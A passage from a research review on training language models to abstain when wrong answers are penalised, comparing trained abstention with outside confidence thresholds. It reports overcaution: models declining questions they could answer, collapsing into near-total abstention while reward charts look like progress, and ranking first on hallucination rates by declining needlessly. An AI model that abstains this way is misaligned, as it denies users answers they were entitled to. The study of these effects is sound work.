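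The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both the reward and the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so both then have about 250 times less effect. The model can therefore go on giving almost no answers for a very long time. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from −0.6 to almost zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

Che and colleagues prove that this collapse can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average. The puzzle results fit that condition. The copy trained without a penalty got about 84% right. At that accuracy, always answering would score slightly above zero at a penalty of 5, where the model stayed selective. It would score about −0.8 at a penalty of 10, where the model nearly collapsed, and about −2.4 at 20, where it did collapse. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee collapse,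 though. In the medical tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, always answering would have lost heavily at a penalty of 5, but the trained model still answered 7% of questions and got 87% of those right.

Che and colleagues found another problem in a common training method that compares several attempts at the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions, the wrong answer's adjusted reward is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A lone right answer gets +2.6. Once answers become rare, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the method trains the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With an intended penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when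 it is more than 82% likely to be right, so the method encourages it to answer questions in the 50 to 82% range that it should decline.

Within ten training steps, the penalty made a model with 1.5 billion parameters stop answering questions it could still solve. Che and colleagues propose having the model always answer and report its confidence, and scoring it so that accurate confidence reports are rewarded. The developer applies the confidence threshold later. In their tests, this approach raised the share of questions answered, the accuracy and the quality of the confidence reports.

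### Can one model learn many penalties?

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, and a user's stakes change from one question to the next. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained a single mathematics model on prompts that stated a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. It abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained only on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

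In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with rewards that matched the threshold stated in each prompt. They used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in training, then tested the model at 65% and 85%. A control model was trained on the same prompts but always rewarded as if the threshold were 75%. The first model scored higher on average, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference could have been due to chance. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points in the first model and 2.2 in the control model, so matching the reward to the prompt gave no visible extra control over how often the model answered.

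The scoring method may partly explain this. Terven and colleagues gave a reward of $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. During training, they compared the rewards within each group of eight attempts at a question. When all eight attempts are answers, changing the threshold $t$ shifts every reward by the same amount, so the change cancels out in the comparison. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

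Moon instead trained a version of OLMo 3 on correct decisions about when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%, based on an estimate of the model's chance of being right. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, as it should, with rates of 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At 75%, however, it did no better than never answering.

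Both versions also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, the share of questions they answered jumped to about 93% when Moon asked for replies of a few words. The same kind of training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at a threshold it had not been trained on, although Moon ran that experiment only once.

### Thresholds applied outside the model

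A simpler approach is to let the model answer every question, estimate the chance that each answer is right, and use code to withhold answers whose estimate falls below a threshold. Code applies the threshold the same way every time. A common way to estimate the chance is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to "yes". These probabilities need recalibrating on questions with known answers.

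Across Moon's 12 versions, the models answered 46% of questions with an outside threshold of 50%, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, they answered only 7%, and 82% of those answers were right. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the outside threshold earned about 18 points per 100 questions and the prompt about 5. There was no clear difference between the two methods at a threshold of 75%.

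Terven and colleagues also trained a second copy of their model to judge answers. They trained this judge only on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, while NQ-Open contains questions people typed into a search engine. The table averages the results at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | TriviaQA answered | Wrong among those | NQ-Open answered | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
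| Model's own estimate, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

With the judge, the system answered more questions on TriviaQA and made fewer errors. The recalibrated estimate was far too strict at the 85% threshold, where it released two answers out of 2,000 even though the model had right answers to at least 900 of those questions. At the same threshold, the judge released about 21% of answers, and 11% of those were wrong.

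It is hard to tell whether training a model to abstain works better than applying an outside threshold when the models being compared answer different shares of the questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right may not be better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, because the second might also get 99% right on the 5% it is surest of. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore adjusted an outside threshold to match the share of questions each abstention-trained model answered. They used three models and three sets of factual questions.

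Models trained with TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers, abstentions and wrong answers differently, made fewer errors than the original models did with an outside threshold. This was mostly because the training had improved their answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model for accuracy alone, then applied a threshold to a confidence estimate drawn from its internal activity. It did slightly better than TruthRL, with 26.0% of its answers wrong on average, compared with 27.4%, and a lower rate in 17 of 27 comparisons.

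The outside threshold was also much easier to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained the TruthRL models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.5, 0 or 0.5 for abstaining. These abstention rewards correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine cases, the share of questions answered changed by less than five percentage points across the three settings.

Mohamadi and colleagues got the opposite result at high penalties. They compared their mathematics models with one trained to state its confidence. At a penalty of 10, applying a threshold to the stated confidence gave 42.7% right answers and 2.6% wrong, while their own model got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. Many right answers had a stated confidence below the required 91%, and some wrong ones were above it. How well an outside threshold works depends on the confidence estimate, and Zhang and colleagues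 used a different kind of estimate on a different kind of question. At a penalty of 1, the two approaches were nearly equal on the mathematics test.

### When the questions change

An outside threshold relies on labelled examples and can fail when new questions differ from them. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes questions about obscure people and things, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75% and scored lower than it would have by never answering. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the system too cautious, but it still scored higher than the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%.

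The judge trained by Terven and colleagues had a similar problem. On NQ-Open it made fewer errors than the recalibrated estimate, but 43% of the answers it released were marked wrong, well above what either threshold allows. Some of those answers were probably right, because the automatic grader looked for exact matches, and a partial review by a person with AI help found valid answers that it had rejected. Correcting the grades of the reviewed answers brought the judge's score close to zero but not clearly above it.

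Training a model to abstain transferred better to new questions in one medical test. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on short exam questions and tested it on questions with much longer descriptions of patients. With a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer, 87.0% of the model's answers to the short questions were right, as were 85.7% of its answers to the longer ones, both above the required 83.3%. But it answered only 7% of the short questions and 6% of the longer ones. The change was also modest, since both sets are multiple-choice medical exams.

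### How many abstentions are needless?

Needless abstentions are harder to count than wrong answers because someone has to find out what the model would have answered. Zhang and colleagues used each model's answers from before training to check. About 84% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions the original model had got wrong, so roughly one in six withheld an answer that had been right. Using a good outside estimate to decide when to abstain worked equally well, but with a cruder estimate, based on the probability of the answer's words, about four in ten abstentions withheld a right answer.

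Mohamadi and colleagues ran a similar check on their mathematics models. The model trained with a penalty of 1 usually abstained on 154 of 2,538 problems, and the model trained without a penalty got 34% of those right. The model trained with a penalty of 10 usually abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalised model got 75% of those right.

In hindsight, most of those 878 abstentions were unnecessary. But at a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when it is 91% sure, so declining a group of problems with a 75% success rate is reasonable if the model can't tell which ones it would solve. Abstaining is harder to defend on one logic puzzle, where the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% of its attempts, even though the unpenalised model solved the puzzle every time.

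The same distinction matters for Moon's results. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When forced to answer those 483, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 155 right answers. Declining all 483 would be the best policy for a model that couldn't tell which of its answers were right, but the outside threshold's success suggests that these models usually had some idea.

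Models can be too cautious when errors do little harm, as well as too bold when errors do serious harm. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although its instructions set a threshold of only 10%. Both faults could have the same cause, since a model that barely adjusts to the stakes will abstain too often when they are low and too rarely when they are high.

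### Current models on a test that penalises errors

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. At its launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

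Scores have since risen a great deal. On a late-2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its score implies that it got about 22% of questions wrong and abstained on about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on at most 66%, because it ranks below three other entries with accuracies of 66% or more. Its score then implies that it was wrong on at most about 12% and abstained on at least 22%. It leads because it abstained on more of the questions it would have got wrong.

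The models would rank in the same order at higher penalties if their answers stayed the same. Fable 5.1's score would fall below zero at a penalty of about 3, and Gemini 4 Carbon's at 5.5 or more. But the benchmark uses a single penalty, so it can't show whether either model would answer less often if the penalty were nine points.

The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It declined nearly every question that it didn't answer correctly. The rate doesn't measure how many of those questions the model could have answered correctly, so a model can rank first by abstaining needlessly.
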